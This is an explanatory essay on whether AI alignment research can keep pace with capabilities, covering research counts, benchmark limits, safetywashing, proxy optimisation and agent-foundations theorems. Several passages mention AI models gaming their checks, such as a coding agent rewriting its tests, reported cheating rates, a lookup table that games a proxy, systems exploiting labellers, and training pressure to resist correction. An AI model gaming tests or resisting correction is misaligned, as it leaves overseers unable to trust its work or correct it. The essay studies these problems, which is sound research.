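Sutton (2019) argues in *The Bitter Lesson* that 70 years of AI research show that general methods that make use of growing computing power work best. Over the length of one project, computing power hardly changes, so researchers gain most by building in what they know about the problem. Over a longer period, computing power becomes far cheaper, and the built-in knowledge gets in the way. Deep Blue won at chess by searching huge numbers of positions, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of the game. The same happened in Go 20 years later, with learning from self-play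 added to search. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed ways of finding edges and shapes.

This supports the idea that broad abilities come from broad methods, which for Sutton are search and learning. It doesn't lend the same support to a theory of minds, because he thinks the contents of minds are endlessly complex and that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about them. He thinks they should build only the methods that let a system make its own discoveries. His examples don't rely entirely on general methods, since he says that vision networks still use convolution and certain invariances, which encode human knowledge about images. They also come from fields where success, such as winning a game or transcribing a sentence correctly, is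 fairly easy to measure.

### Competing lessons from the same history

Soares agreed in 2023 that AI had stopped being a science of minds. Early researchers looked for a working theory of cognition and failed to find one, and most of their successors turned to training enormous networks. He thinks the prospects for aligning smarter-than-human AI are dim unless a science of artificial minds develops. People with such a science could write small programs by hand that do things only trained networks can do now, or predict a system's strange failures before seeing them.

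Even a good theory might fail in new conditions. Soares compares such a theory to Newtonian mechanics, which can put a satellite into orbit but would misdirect a payload sent to a distant planet at close to the speed of light. The only warnings were small anomalies, such as one in Mercury's orbit.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later joined OpenAI's team for aligning superhuman systems, drew nearly the opposite lesson the same year. Deep learning had advanced through experiments, intuition and crude tricks, with little help from sophisticated theory, and he expected alignment to advance in the same way. He was sceptical of work based on proofs or abstract decision theory. But he also expected existing techniques, which depend on human supervision, to fail once people could no longer check a model's work. He wanted researchers to identify methods that might still work then and test them on current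 models. He liked one attempt to detect, without human labels, whether a model is being honest. Both men want tools that will work on more capable systems, but they disagree about whether experiments can find them.

Yudkowsky gives an example of how long the search can take. Each unit in a neural network passes its input through a simple function. For decades most networks used the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which maps any number to between 0 and 1. Its slope is never more than 0.25, and backpropagation multiplies the slopes of successive layers. Ignoring the parameters' effect, a signal passing back through 20 layers shrinks to at most 0.25²⁰ of its size, or about one part in a trillion. The rectified linear unit (ReLU) is simply max(x, 0). Its slope is 1 for every positive input, so the signal can pass through without shrinking.

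Yudkowsky imagines a textbook from a century in the future, containing similarly simple ideas for alignment that work reliably in practice. He thinks people could use it to build an aligned superintelligence in six months, but will otherwise be relying on the equivalent of sigmoids. His ReLU example makes it plausible that a robust answer can be simple and still take decades to find. It doesn't show that finding such an answer requires a theory of minds, because researchers adopted ReLU without that theory.

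### When the score hides the failure

Trial and error suited capabilities research because failures usually affected something researchers were already measuring. A deep network that can't pass signals back through its layers learns slowly, and its loss stays high. Besiroglu and colleagues could tell something was wrong with the published Chinchilla constants, partly because the constants implied training on about 70 tokens per parameter, while Chinchilla itself was trained on 20. But an alignment failure may leave the score unchanged or even improve it, as when the coding agent passes its tests by rewriting them.

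Capability failures can go unnoticed too. Two of the designs that Zhao, Lu and colleagues tested had losses only 2.4% and 3.0% above the standard transformer's, but scored 16 and 6 percentage points lower on the benchmarks. The researchers caught this by measuring benchmark scores as well as loss, and hidden tests provide a similar second check on coding agents. As long as people can still devise checks that a system can't pass by cheating, trial and error can produce alignment methods as well, though perhaps not fast enough.

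The comparison fails when people can no longer tell good work from bad, the difficulty Aschenbrenner himself raises. Soares adds that a test may not reproduce the situation that matters. A town could make a man its mock dictator and watch how he behaves, but he would know that the townspeople could still overpower him, so his good conduct would be weak evidence of what he would do with a real army. The consequences of a mistake may also differ. Hoffmann and colleagues could train hundreds of models and learn from the poor ones, whereas Yudkowsky expects the first serious failure of a sufficiently capable system to be fatal.

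In capabilities research, theory has mostly followed practice. Simon and colleagues compare this with steam engines, which helped motivate thermodynamics, and early aircraft, which helped motivate an aerodynamic theory that later improved aircraft design. Theory has begun to help in deep learning too, for instance by letting developers carry training settings over from small models to large ones. This history is evidence against the claim that foundational theory must come first. It is stronger evidence that methods can transfer very widely, and that people find them by testing many candidates against a measure of success. To find general alignment tools in the same way, researchers would need a measure that distinguishes honest work from cheating even when the system is better at the task than they are.

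## How does the output of alignment research compare with decades of capabilities progress?

According to the fifth premise, alignment research has produced far less than capabilities research. Some of that difference might only reflect how little work people have put into alignment, so it helps to compare the inputs to each field before comparing the results.

Capabilities research is about 70 years old by Sutton's reckoning. MIRI dates from 2000, but Amodei and colleagues published their list of concrete safety problems only in 2016. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed safety papers and found that publication had been growing since 2016. They see the field as a continuation of decades of engineering work on robust and reliable systems. The largest group of papers in their review deals with noisy or unusual data. Handling such data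 better makes a system more accurate but has little to do with its goals, so this older work adds few years to the history of alignment itself.

### Papers

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, explains in *How we define AI safety* that there is no widely accepted definition of safety research, so any count of papers depends on the definition used. ETO chose a very broad one and trained a model to find articles that fit. Its *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that there were about 45,000 English-language safety articles from 2018 to 2023, roughly 2% of all AI research. Annual output more than quadrupled over that period, but the rest of AI research was growing too. ETO's *AI safety* has newer figures, which show that American organisations contributed to 11,829 articles from 2019 to 2024. That was 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000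 worldwide.

*How much of ML research is about AI safety?* used a narrower definition, centred on frontier models and misalignment. A language model classified all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at three leading machine-learning conferences, using their titles and abstracts, and labelled 2,328 as safety papers. The share of safety papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026.

The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), also gives a share of about 8% for the general AI conferences, but describes it as flat since 2019. Stanford HAI searched for keywords on "responsible AI", which covers privacy, fairness and transparency as well as safety, so its share was already high at the start. The available figures can therefore be used to argue either that the field is booming or that it is stagnating.

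The conference count includes 2,328 safety papers and 53,466 others, or about 23 others for every safety paper. For 2026 alone the ratio is about 11 to 1. The others are not all capabilities papers, since they include work on fairness and reliability, which the classifier put in separate categories. The count also leaves out the preprints, workshop papers and blog posts in which much safety research appears, which makes alignment look smaller than it is relative to capabilities. It leaves out the capabilities research that companies keep to themselves as well, which makes alignment look larger.

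The 2,328 papers are also mixed. About a third concern adversarial robustness, red-teaming or safeguards, and much of that work aims to stop people from attacking or misusing a model. Only 27 papers belong to agent foundations, the search for mathematical accounts of agency and goals. That is about one in every 2,070 papers the conferences accepted, although researchers in this area often publish elsewhere.

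### People and money

By a rough estimate, organisations that focus on AI safety had 600 people working full-time on technical research in 2025, about twice as many as in 2022. The estimate omits many academics who work on safety outside these organisations, and company researchers who split their time between safety and other work.

Olson's Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (2026) likens the companies' investment in safety roles to a rounding error compared with their spending on more powerful systems. According to Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, she counted roughly 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. That is about 3.4%, but the count has no clear definition of safety work, and the other employees presumably include many who do no research.

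The companies' publications are an even less reliable guide. Lennart Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* used a language model to classify the titles of 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers. The safety share appeared to be rising at OpenAI and falling at Anthropic. Commenters pointed out that Anthropic publishes many of its safety posts on a separate site, which Finke had not searched, and that all three companies leave most of their work on improving language models unpublished. A company could therefore raise its apparent safety share by publishing less of its capabilities research.

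Acknowledgements in conference papers give a partial view of charitable funding. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* found that 120 safety papers credited the foundation Open Philanthropy, while 10 credited the Long-Term Future Fund, the next most frequent philanthropic funder. These counts don't include amounts, but they suggest that much of the philanthropic support for this work has come from one source.

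### Capabilities on a common scale

The results of capabilities research are easier to rank. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines scores from many benchmarks into its Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, and its GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. The index puts models from different companies and years on one scale, though its points have no meaning outside it.

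METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. GPT-4's time horizon was 3.5 minutes. In May 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, which is at least 270 times as long. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the newest models are at the limit of what it can reliably measure.

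Individual benchmarks show similar gains. Agents' success rate on OSWorld, a set of ordinary computer tasks, rose from 12% to about 66%, according to Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026). On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software, scores rose from 60% to nearly 100% in a year, as The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026) reports. The SWE-bench figure calls for some caution because OpenAI's February 2026 audit of the benchmark found that models had seen some of the problems in training and that at least 59.4% of the 138 hard problems it checked had flawed tests. Capability measures can be faulty too, but there are enough of them that a fault in one doesn't put the overall trend in doubt.

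### Why alignment has no comparable index

Stanford HAI compared which test results developers had published for seven leading models. Nearly all the models had scores on the same few capability benchmarks, but most scores on responsible-AI benchmarks were missing. Only Claude Opus 4.5 had results on more than two of the responsible-AI benchmarks. The companies do test for safety internally, but they rarely publish results that outsiders can compare. In 2025, the average score on an index of how much developers disclose fell from 58 to 40.

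Even when outsiders run the same kind of test every year, the results can be hard to compare. One leaderboard measures how often models add false information when they summarise documents. The rates for its top models ranged from 1.3% to 2.9% one year and from 1.8% to 5.4% the next. Stanford HAI notes that the two lists contain different models, so the figures don't show that models got worse.

Counts of real failures are an unreliable measure of alignment progress, because many incidents have nothing to do with alignment. The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025. The 2025 incidents include scammers using fake videos of the actor Jin Dong to get money from his fans, and the AI systems did what their users intended. The number of incidents can also rise simply because more people use AI.

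Anthropic's own ratings of misalignment risk come closer to assessing alignment. The company rated the risk "very low" for Claude Opus 5 and one step worse, "low", for the later Opus 5.5. A risk rating depends on how much damage a model could do as well as on what it is inclined to do, so a more capable model with the same aims could get a worse rating. Two ratings on a verbal scale are also too few to show a trend.

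Better disclosure would solve only part of the problem. A capability test needs a task and a way to tell whether the model did it, but an alignment test has to measure what a model tends to do, which varies greatly with the situation. GPT-5's cheating rate, for example, depended heavily on which kind of coding task Zhong and colleagues gave it. Anyone building an index would have to decide how much weight to give each kind of task and how hard testers should try to provoke bad behaviour. On one safety benchmark, several leading models earned good ratings under ordinary use, but all the models tested did worse when testers tried to get around their defences.

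There is also no agreement on what should count toward an overall score. Stanford HAI reports that training a model to do better on one aspect of responsible AI often makes it worse on another, and that gains in safety can reduce accuracy. Combining these into a single score would require deciding how much weight to give each.

### Safety scores that track capability

Scores on some safety benchmarks rise from one model to the next, but the rise may have little to do with safety research. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested this on 26 chat models in *Safetywashing*. They calculated a capabilities score for each model from its results on 12 capability benchmarks, using the weighted combination of results on which the models differed most. This combination explained about 71% of the variation. They arranged every safety benchmark so that a higher score meant a safer model, then measured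 how closely each benchmark's ranking of the models matched their ranking by capability. A correlation of 100% means that the rankings are identical, 0% that they are unrelated, and −100% that one is the reverse of the other.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts; used in research on supervising stronger models | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
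| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer in conversation | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions such as loan approvals | 33.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text-based games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the answer the user prefers | −66.8% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5%, so the first four safety benchmarks behave much like additional capability benchmarks. A developer could train a larger model, see these scores rise and announce an advance in safety. Ren and colleagues call this "safetywashing" and say it can happen without intent to mislead.

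Ren and colleagues' work on calibration shows how a reasonable measure can end up tracking capability. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Researchers often use the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where lower is better. Suppose one model answers yes-or-no questions with 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time. Its calibration is perfect, and its score is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. Another model always answers with 100% confidence and is right 90% of the time. It is overconfident, but it gets a better score of 0.9 × 0² + 0.1 × 1² = 0.10. The Brier score depends on accuracy as well as calibration, and across language models Ren and colleagues found that it had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with only 20.1% for a measure of calibration error alone.

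Companies with the most computing power may also do the most alignment work, which would produce the same correlations. But among base models, TruthfulQA still had a 69.7% correlation with capability, and sycophancy a correlation of −65.6%. Base models have not yet had the extra training that turns them into assistants, so the companies' alignment work is less likely to be the whole explanation.

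An improvement can be real even if the score correlates highly with capabilities. If larger models repeat fewer misconceptions, their users are better off. But the high correlation means that capabilities research may deserve the credit, in which case the score can't measure what alignment research has added. The study's models date from 2024 or earlier, and developers may since have changed how propensities such as sycophancy vary with capability.

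### Few people or a hard problem?

Without an index of progress, the comparison depends largely on the judgement of people in the field. Rob Bensinger, who wrote MIRI's 2023 essay, saw little progress over the previous decade, while Garriga-Alonso and Dalrymple were much more hopeful in 2026. These judgements don't directly contradict one another. Dalrymple's estimate of the risk could have fallen because models turned out easier to align than he had feared, even if researchers had found no general tools.

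Bensinger also named abilities the field lacked, which are easier to check than an overall verdict. He wanted people to be able to inspect an AI system developing nanotechnology and confirm that it was thinking only about a particular room, represented the intended goal internally, or was unable to think about humans. He saw no obvious way to do this with opaque neural networks, even with unlimited time to pursue relatively concrete research directions.

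He judged the preceding decade before most of the work was published. About 43% of the safety papers in the conference count are from 2026, even though one of that year's three conferences had not yet taken place. Because so few people were working on alignment, the slow progress could reflect either the difficulty of the problem or the shortage of researchers.

If the shortage of people is the main problem, results should improve as the field grows. The number of safety papers a year has risen more than a hundredfold since 2019, but nobody can say whether understanding has grown as quickly, for the same reasons that an index of progress is difficult to build. Results may also lag behind growth because many new researchers are near the start of their careers and experienced supervisors are scarce. Research fellowships expect to produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026. Much of the growth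 has come from people with no visible connection to the dedicated safety organisations. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to one of those organisations or their funders, compared with 150 of the 954 papers that *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* could check for 2026.

In his essay, Bensinger gives a reason to expect slow progress even with more people. He writes that in computer security and safety-critical software, robust versions of a program have almost always lagged far behind ordinary versions. Security has a large workforce and strong commercial incentives, so a shortage of staff can't fully explain the lag there. The comparison isn't exact, because security engineers have to defend against hostile people who adapt, while alignment researchers may be able to prevent the system from becoming hostile in the first place.

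### Work that belongs to both sides

Soares argued in 2023 that alignment and capabilities research are intertwined. He expects the inside of a trained network to be a tangle of coincidences and improvised tricks, which researchers would have to understand to aim the system properly. Researchers who understood it could also see where it is inefficient or works against itself. He guesses that this understanding will produce large gains in capability before it produces large gains in alignment, so alignment will always be catching up.

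Training on human feedback can be counted as either alignment or capabilities research. One argument that Ren and colleagues examine is that people prefer more competent answers, so training a model to satisfy human preferences also makes it more competent. This makes it difficult to say how much alignment research has produced. It has had an enormous practical success if useful chatbots count as one of its products, but much less if they count as a product of capabilities research. The tally of papers is just as sensitive to how work is classified. Interpretability, which studies a model's internal computations, and alignment training together account for 1,114 of the 2,328 safety papers. Counting all of them as capabilities research would cut the safety share from 4.2% to 2.2%.

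The two kinds of research don't overlap completely. Ren and colleagues cite methods that made models markedly more robust without necessarily making them more capable in general, and they found several safety measures with little relation to capability. Soares also calls his prediction about which gains come first a guess. But if he is right about most useful alignment research, comparing the two fields' output understates the problem, because some of what alignment researchers discover will widen the gap between alignment and capabilities.

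### Telling real solutions from false ones

Counting alignment results is useful only if people can recognise a result. A commenter on Finke's analysis thought none of the three companies was doing any safety work that could prevent human extinction. To anyone who agrees, the number of publications is irrelevant.

Soares explains why such disputes are hard to settle. He imagines that the world has halted AI progress and officials must decide which teams may continue. One team points out that its model rarely says anything offensive. Another has tests suggesting that its model can't yet deceive people, and a third has a model that behaves submissively. Others plan to have AI systems solve alignment, or to give them incentives to report one another. Each claim rests on a different kind of evidence, and there is no shared theory for comparing them. Soares expects the officials to fail, partly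 because the companies eager to continue have money and influence. A regulator would also find it hard to keep refusing permission without being able to say exactly what is missing.

He thinks the task would be hard but perhaps manageable if several teams had shown that they understood current systems in detail and had competing theories of how larger ones would behave. Officials could then follow the scientists' consensus, as they try to do in other fields.

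Soares discounts good answers to moral questions because he thinks they mainly show that a model can predict what people want to hear. Some evidence now supports him. Ren and colleagues found that recognition of moral considerations improved with capability, while sycophancy got worse. They suggest that knowing about ethics may be different from being inclined to act on it, but warn against relying on that distinction without testing each benchmark. The result is equally compatible with Millidge's view that models learn human values easily.

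Ren and colleagues recommend reporting every new safety benchmark's correlation with capability. Officials could then discount claimed progress that a larger model would have achieved anyway. They would still have to judge whether a benchmark measures anything important, since a low correlation is not evidence that it does.

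## What would a theory that holds in every situation have to provide?

Soares's imaginary officials have no shared theory for judging whether an alignment method works. Researchers in agent foundations are trying to build one. In *Why Agent Foundations?*, John Wentworth explains why, starting with a deliberately naive plan in which people label outcomes as good or bad and developers train an AI system to seek the good ones.

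Yudkowsky's objections about feedback apply to this plan because a system can exploit the labellers' mistakes or learn a goal that matches their labels only in training. Wentworth adds that neither failure looks serious until the system optimises hard.

Wentworth illustrates this with a story about a Soviet nail factory. The factory made tiny, useless nails when planners rewarded the number of nails, and heavy lumps of steel when they rewarded total weight. A True Name, in Wentworth's sense, is a mathematical definition that would still work however hard the factory tried to exploit it.

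His main example comes from information theory. The designers of some secure equipment worry that its radio emissions reveal its internal signals, so they make sure the two have zero correlation. An adversary can still extract secrets with more advanced statistics. Suppose the internal signal is −1, 0 or 1, equally often, and the radio signal is its square. The correlation is zero because −1 and 1 produce the same radio signal and cancel out. But anyone who picks up a 0 knows that the internal signal was 0.

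Mutual information measures how much one signal reduces uncertainty about another. In this example it is 0.92 bits, out of the 1.58 bits in the internal signal. It is zero only when the signals are statistically independent, in which case nobody can learn anything about the internal signal by analyzing the radio signal.

Critics of the example point out that real equipment always leaks a little, and that nobody can confirm zero mutual information from a finite sample. Engineers can accept this if shielding makes the leak small enough. A more serious problem is that someone may apply the right definition to the wrong quantities. Suppose the secret is a random bit, the equipment's power use reveals a second random bit, and the radio signal is 1 only when the two bits differ. Neither the radio signal nor the power use reveals anything about the secret by itself, but together they reveal it completely.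 The designers therefore have to consider everything the adversary can observe, because a True Name protects them only against unexpected ways of exploiting the outputs they know about.

### How to tell that a definition generalises

In 1665 people knew force mainly as the feeling of a push or a pull. Someone could have defined it as the distance a spring stretches, but would have had little reason to expect that definition to work elsewhere. Wentworth thinks the best evidence that a definition would work elsewhere came from a reliable relationship between several concepts, force = mass × acceleration. A pull that accelerates a 1 kg cart at 6 metres per second squared will accelerate a 2 kg cart at 3 and a 3 kg cart at 2. For mathematical concepts such as information, most of this evidence comes from proofs.

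A good definition should also fit very different examples of the same concept. In an interview on episode 15 of the AXRP podcast (2022), Wentworth discusses agency in E. coli bacteria, which find their way to sugar, and in financial markets. His strictest test of a definition is to show, by both proof and experiment, that whatever fits it also has the other properties people expect of the concept.

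This way of working explains why research on human values leads to subjects that seem unrelated. To define what it means for Alice to want an apple, a researcher might start with a utility function, which gives every outcome a score. But Alice scores outcomes as she understands them, so the researcher must also define a world model and explain what connects the apple in Alice's model to a real one. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a further difficulty, which is that a real agent is part of the world it is trying to model and has to reason about itself, while traditional theories treat an agent as separate from its environment.

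Nobody has found a True Name for human values, and there may not be one. People's preferences come from a lifetime of experience and partly conflict. Asking an AI system to do whatever a person will approve of afterwards doesn't solve this, because the system could brainwash the person. Wentworth replies that a simple way of pointing to values might be enough. What makes a nail valuable is complicated, but competition and reputation lead factories to make good nails anyway. Economists can state when this arrangement breaks down, such as when a factory owner is clever enough to get around the market. So a simple pointer to something complicated can exist, but this one fails against a very capable optimiser, which is the case that matters most for alignment.

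Wentworth accepts that people might also find a working method by accident. Markets produced good nails long before anyone had a mathematical theory of markets. But people got markets and encryption disastrously wrong many times, and without a theory it was hard to know which parts of a working system were essential.

### Why a slightly wrong proxy can be safe

The search for True Names can sound like a demand for perfection, but a proxy can be slightly wrong everywhere without doing much harm. Let u(x) be the true value of an option x, and let v(x) be its proxy score. Suppose the two never differ by more than ε. Call the option with the highest true value a, and the option with the highest proxy score b. Then:

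- u(b) ≥ v(b) − ε, because the proxy overstates b's value by at most ε.
- v(b) ≥ v(a), because b has the highest proxy score.
- v(a) ≥ u(a) − ε, because the proxy understates a's value by at most ε.

Together, these give u(b) ≥ u(a) − 2ε. Choosing by the proxy therefore lowers u by at most 2ε, however many options there are and however thoroughly the system searches them.

Suppose a coding agent can write any of 1,000 programs, and each program's test score is always within 3 points of its true quality. The best program has a quality of 90 and scores 87 on the tests. Another has a quality of 84.5 but scores 87.5, the highest of all. The agent picks that one and loses 5.5 points of quality, which is within the limit of 6, twice the largest possible test error.

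Now replace one of the other programs with a lookup table of the test answers. Its quality is 5 and its test score is 100, so the agent picks it and loses 85 points. The tests are as accurate as before on the other 999 programs, and their average error is still at most about 3.1 points. A developer who checked the tests against 100 randomly chosen programs would have a 90% chance of missing the lookup table.

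A weaker agent that couldn't write the lookup table would still lose only 5.5 points. The proxy is safe for that agent but disastrous for the stronger one, which can reach an option where the proxy is badly wrong. This is why Wentworth treats Goodhart's law as a problem of generalisation. Small errors do little damage if they stay small across all the options a system can reach, and a more capable system can reach more of them.

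A proxy that stays close to the true value everywhere is sufficient but not always necessary. Suppose the proxy equals the true value plus an independent random error. If extremely good options are more common than extremely large errors, selecting harder on the proxy still finds ever better options. Developers would need to know which is more common, and they can learn little about that from ordinary cases.

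Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* examines a model in which a proxy leaves out some of the things people care about. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, who introduced the model in 2020, proved that if resources are limited and more of each measured feature always raises the proxy, maximising the proxy drives every omitted feature to its lowest possible level. In one of Neth's examples, true value is happiness x plus beauty y, neither can be negative, and limited resources require 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. True value is highest, at about 6.64, when x and y are both about 3.32. Maximising happiness alone gives an x of about 4.25 and no beauty.

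Whether this does harm depends on the starting point. If x and y both start at 3, the total falls from 6 to 4.25. If both start at 2, the total rises slightly from 4, because beauty can't fall below zero. Neth also criticises the condition that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell used to predict when proxies fail. That condition excludes every scale of value that limits how bad things can get, but proxies can fail on those scales too. He proposes other conditions, so researchers still disagree about exactly when optimising a proxy becomes harmful, even in this simple model.

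### Do different systems form the same concepts?

People who inspect an AI system's goal need to recognise the concepts in that goal. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, this may be possible because many kinds of intelligent system will form the same high-level concepts. These concepts would come from the structure of the world and depend little on how a particular system learned them.

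*The Telephone Theorem* gives part of the mathematical argument, using the game in which players whisper a message down a line. No player can add information about the original message, so the amount can only stay the same or fall. Since it can't fall below zero, it must eventually level off. After many steps, the only information left is what nearly every player passes on almost perfectly. A detail with a 90% chance of surviving each step has about a 0.003% chance of surviving 100 steps, while one with a 99.99% chance at each step has a 99% chance. Something similar happens in a gas, where collisions quickly scramble the details of each molecule's motion while the total energy stays the same. Total energy is therefore one of the few quantities that can be used to predict the gas from a distance.

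*Natural Latents* (2025) turns this idea into two conditions on a hidden variable that summarises what several observations have in common. The variable must account for all the connections between the observations, and it must be possible to work out the variable from each part of the data alone. Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time, and two people each see a different batch of 1,000 flips. Each can estimate the coin's bias to within about 3 percentage points. Once they know the bias, seeing one batch doesn't help them predict the other. The bias therefore approximately meets both conditions, while the result of a single flip does not.

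If two agents use such variables for the same parts of the world, the theory guarantees that they can in principle translate between their concepts, though they would still have to work out which concepts correspond. The paper's case that real systems will use natural latents is more tentative. It rests on intuitive reasons to expect them in systems that have limited room for information or must cope when some inputs are missing or unreliable.

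The Platonic Representation Hypothesis is a related empirical claim that different neural networks come to represent the same things in similar ways. Researchers can test this by giving two models the same pictures or sentences and checking whether the same items have the most similar representations in both. In one experiment, the similarity held even on data from outside the models' training distribution, which suggests that it isn't merely a product of the examples they were trained on.

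This is some evidence for the natural abstraction hypothesis but doesn't establish it. Two models could group the same pictures together even if neither contained a variable that meets the conditions for a natural latent. Today's models also share many design features and learn from data that people made, so their agreement is weak evidence about very different systems. A stronger test would use networks with different designs and data, in a setting where the theory predicts which variable they should share. If equally capable networks used variables with no simple translation between them, that would count against the hypothesis.

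If a concept took a similar form in every capable model, a method for finding it in one model might also work in its successors. But as with Millidge's argument about human values, a shared concept wouldn't determine what a system pursues.

### A theorem about general agents

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved the kind of result that agent foundations aims for. They showed that if an agent is competent enough at a wide enough range of goals, its behaviour contains an accurate model of its environment, regardless of the agent's design or training. They also gave a procedure for extracting that model.

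The environment in the theorem has a fixed, finite set of states, and the agent can always see which one it is in. The agent can eventually get from any state to any other, and the probability that an action taken in one state leads to another never changes. The agent receives a goal of up to n steps and chooses its actions without randomness. Its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent, so if δ is 0.1, it must succeed at least 90% as often.

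The extraction procedure offers the agent bets. Suppose that restarting a server succeeds 35% of the time, and a tester wants to find out whether the agent's behaviour reflects this. The tester sets a goal that the agent can achieve in two ways. If its first action is A, at most 6 of the next 20 restarts must succeed. If its first action is B, more than 6 must succeed. B has a 58% chance, so an ideal agent chooses B. When the tester changes the number from 6 to 7, A has a 60% chance and the agent switches to A. The tester can infer from the switch that restarts succeed about 6 or 7 times in 20, or 30–35% of the time. Repeating this for every action in every state produces a model of the whole environment.

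If P is the true probability of some result and P̂ is the tester's estimate, Richens and colleagues prove that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

With P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the error is at most 0.075. With n = 10,001, it is at most 0.0075. An agent that can handle longer goals must therefore have a more accurate model, even if it fails fairly often. The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If P is 0.001 and n is 101, the error can be 0.0047, almost five times P, so the procedure could miss a rare disaster. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent whose goals concern only the immediate result of its next action doesn't need a world model.

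An experiment tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions, but the extracted models were still accurate on average. As the agents learned to handle longer goals, the models became more accurate at about the rate the theorem predicts.

The result is close to a general analysis tool for alignment. One procedure works for every agent and environment that meet the assumptions, and it needs only the agent's behaviour, so outsiders could use it without access to the agent's parameters. Several safety proposals need an accurate model of the world to check an AI system's plans before it acts. People may not have such a model in a field where the system knows more than they do. Under the theorem, the model they could extract from the agent becomes more accurate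 as the agent becomes more capable, which is when they would most need it. Richens and colleagues leave it to future work to make the procedure practical for large systems.

The theorem, though, recovers what an agent's behaviour reveals about its environment, and the tester must already know the agent's goal. The procedure assumes that the agent will pursue whatever goal the tester sets, which a coding agent that secretly cared about something else might not do. The opposite problem, inferring an unknown goal from behaviour and a world model, is closer to alignment. Researchers can solve it completely only if they know the agent's optimal behaviour in several environments.

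Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed two of the assumptions. His version covers agents that act partly at random and can't see the whole state of their environment, provided that δ is below one half. It still requires goals that refer to the real state of the world, because an agent whose goals refer only to what it observes can achieve them perfectly without knowing how the world works. For example, a coding agent's goal would have to be that the software works, not just that it sees the tests pass. Cifuentes adds that the result might also fail if the agent has to achieve its goals quickly.

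*What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) relaxes the requirement that an agent do well on every goal. It proves that an agent that does well on average across certain families of prediction tasks must keep an internal state that predicts its environment. Capabilities researchers are interested in these theorems too. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) cites the 2025 result as a reason to train language models to simulate the environments in which agents work, to make those agents more capable. This fits Soares's view that a better understanding of AI systems can advance capabilities as well as alignment.

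### Can theory succeed without experiments?

In *Agent foundations*, Alex Altair says he has never felt that his research needed an experiment. The powerful agents he wants to understand don't exist, and building one to study it would be too dangerous. He doesn't think current models show the behaviour that interests him. He also thinks researchers already have enough information about agents and mainly need to understand it better. He wants to follow the example of the theory of computation. Turing worked out much of it in 1936 without running experiments, and people designed the first general-purpose programming languages before they had built machines that could run them.

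A long reply to Altair's essay argues that theories without experimental feedback almost always fail. People remember the elegant mathematics that later proved useful and forget the far larger amount that never did. Computation may be an unusually easy concept to define, so the success in defining it is weak evidence that agency can be defined too. Researchers can already study agents such as humans and current AI models. If a theory explains nothing about either, it is hard to see why anyone should trust it about the first dangerous system.

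Another commenter defended theory by listing major ideas that began with pure thought, including information theory, Turing's machines and Einstein's work on simultaneity. The commenter added that most experiments lead nowhere too, and that a few great successes could make up for many failures. The critic answered that scientists relied on such ideas only after experiments had corrected or confirmed them.

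The critic's argument is stronger on how to check a theory than on where theories come from. Wentworth's own test requires experiments as well as proofs. The good regulator theorem of 1970 shows why a proof alone may not be enough. People often cite it as proof that anything able to control a system must contain a model of it, but Richens and colleagues point out that its "model" could be a rule that takes the same action in every state, which nobody would normally call a model. Their own work is a better example to follow, since they proved a theorem and then tested what happened when its assumptions failed.

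### How much theory alignment needs

One reader of Wentworth's essay argued that there are many possibilities between alignment happening by default and alignment requiring True Names, although the essay can leave the impression that these are the only two. The reader said the possibilities depend on how strongly training pushes a system to resist correction and how quickly that pressure grows with capability. If there is no such pressure, alignment might take almost no extra work. If it is moderate, developers could manage with better supervision and better ways of detecting bad behaviour. They would need a complete theory only if the pressure were so strong that no practical supervision could keep up with it.

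The 2ε bound supports this objection. If supervision keeps the system among options where the proxy is accurate, the proxy doesn't need to be accurate elsewhere. Developers might also benefit from a partial theory. Turing's proof about programs that never stop, for example, doesn't prevent programmers from writing programs that they can prove will stop. Developers could likewise design AI systems to be easier to analyse.

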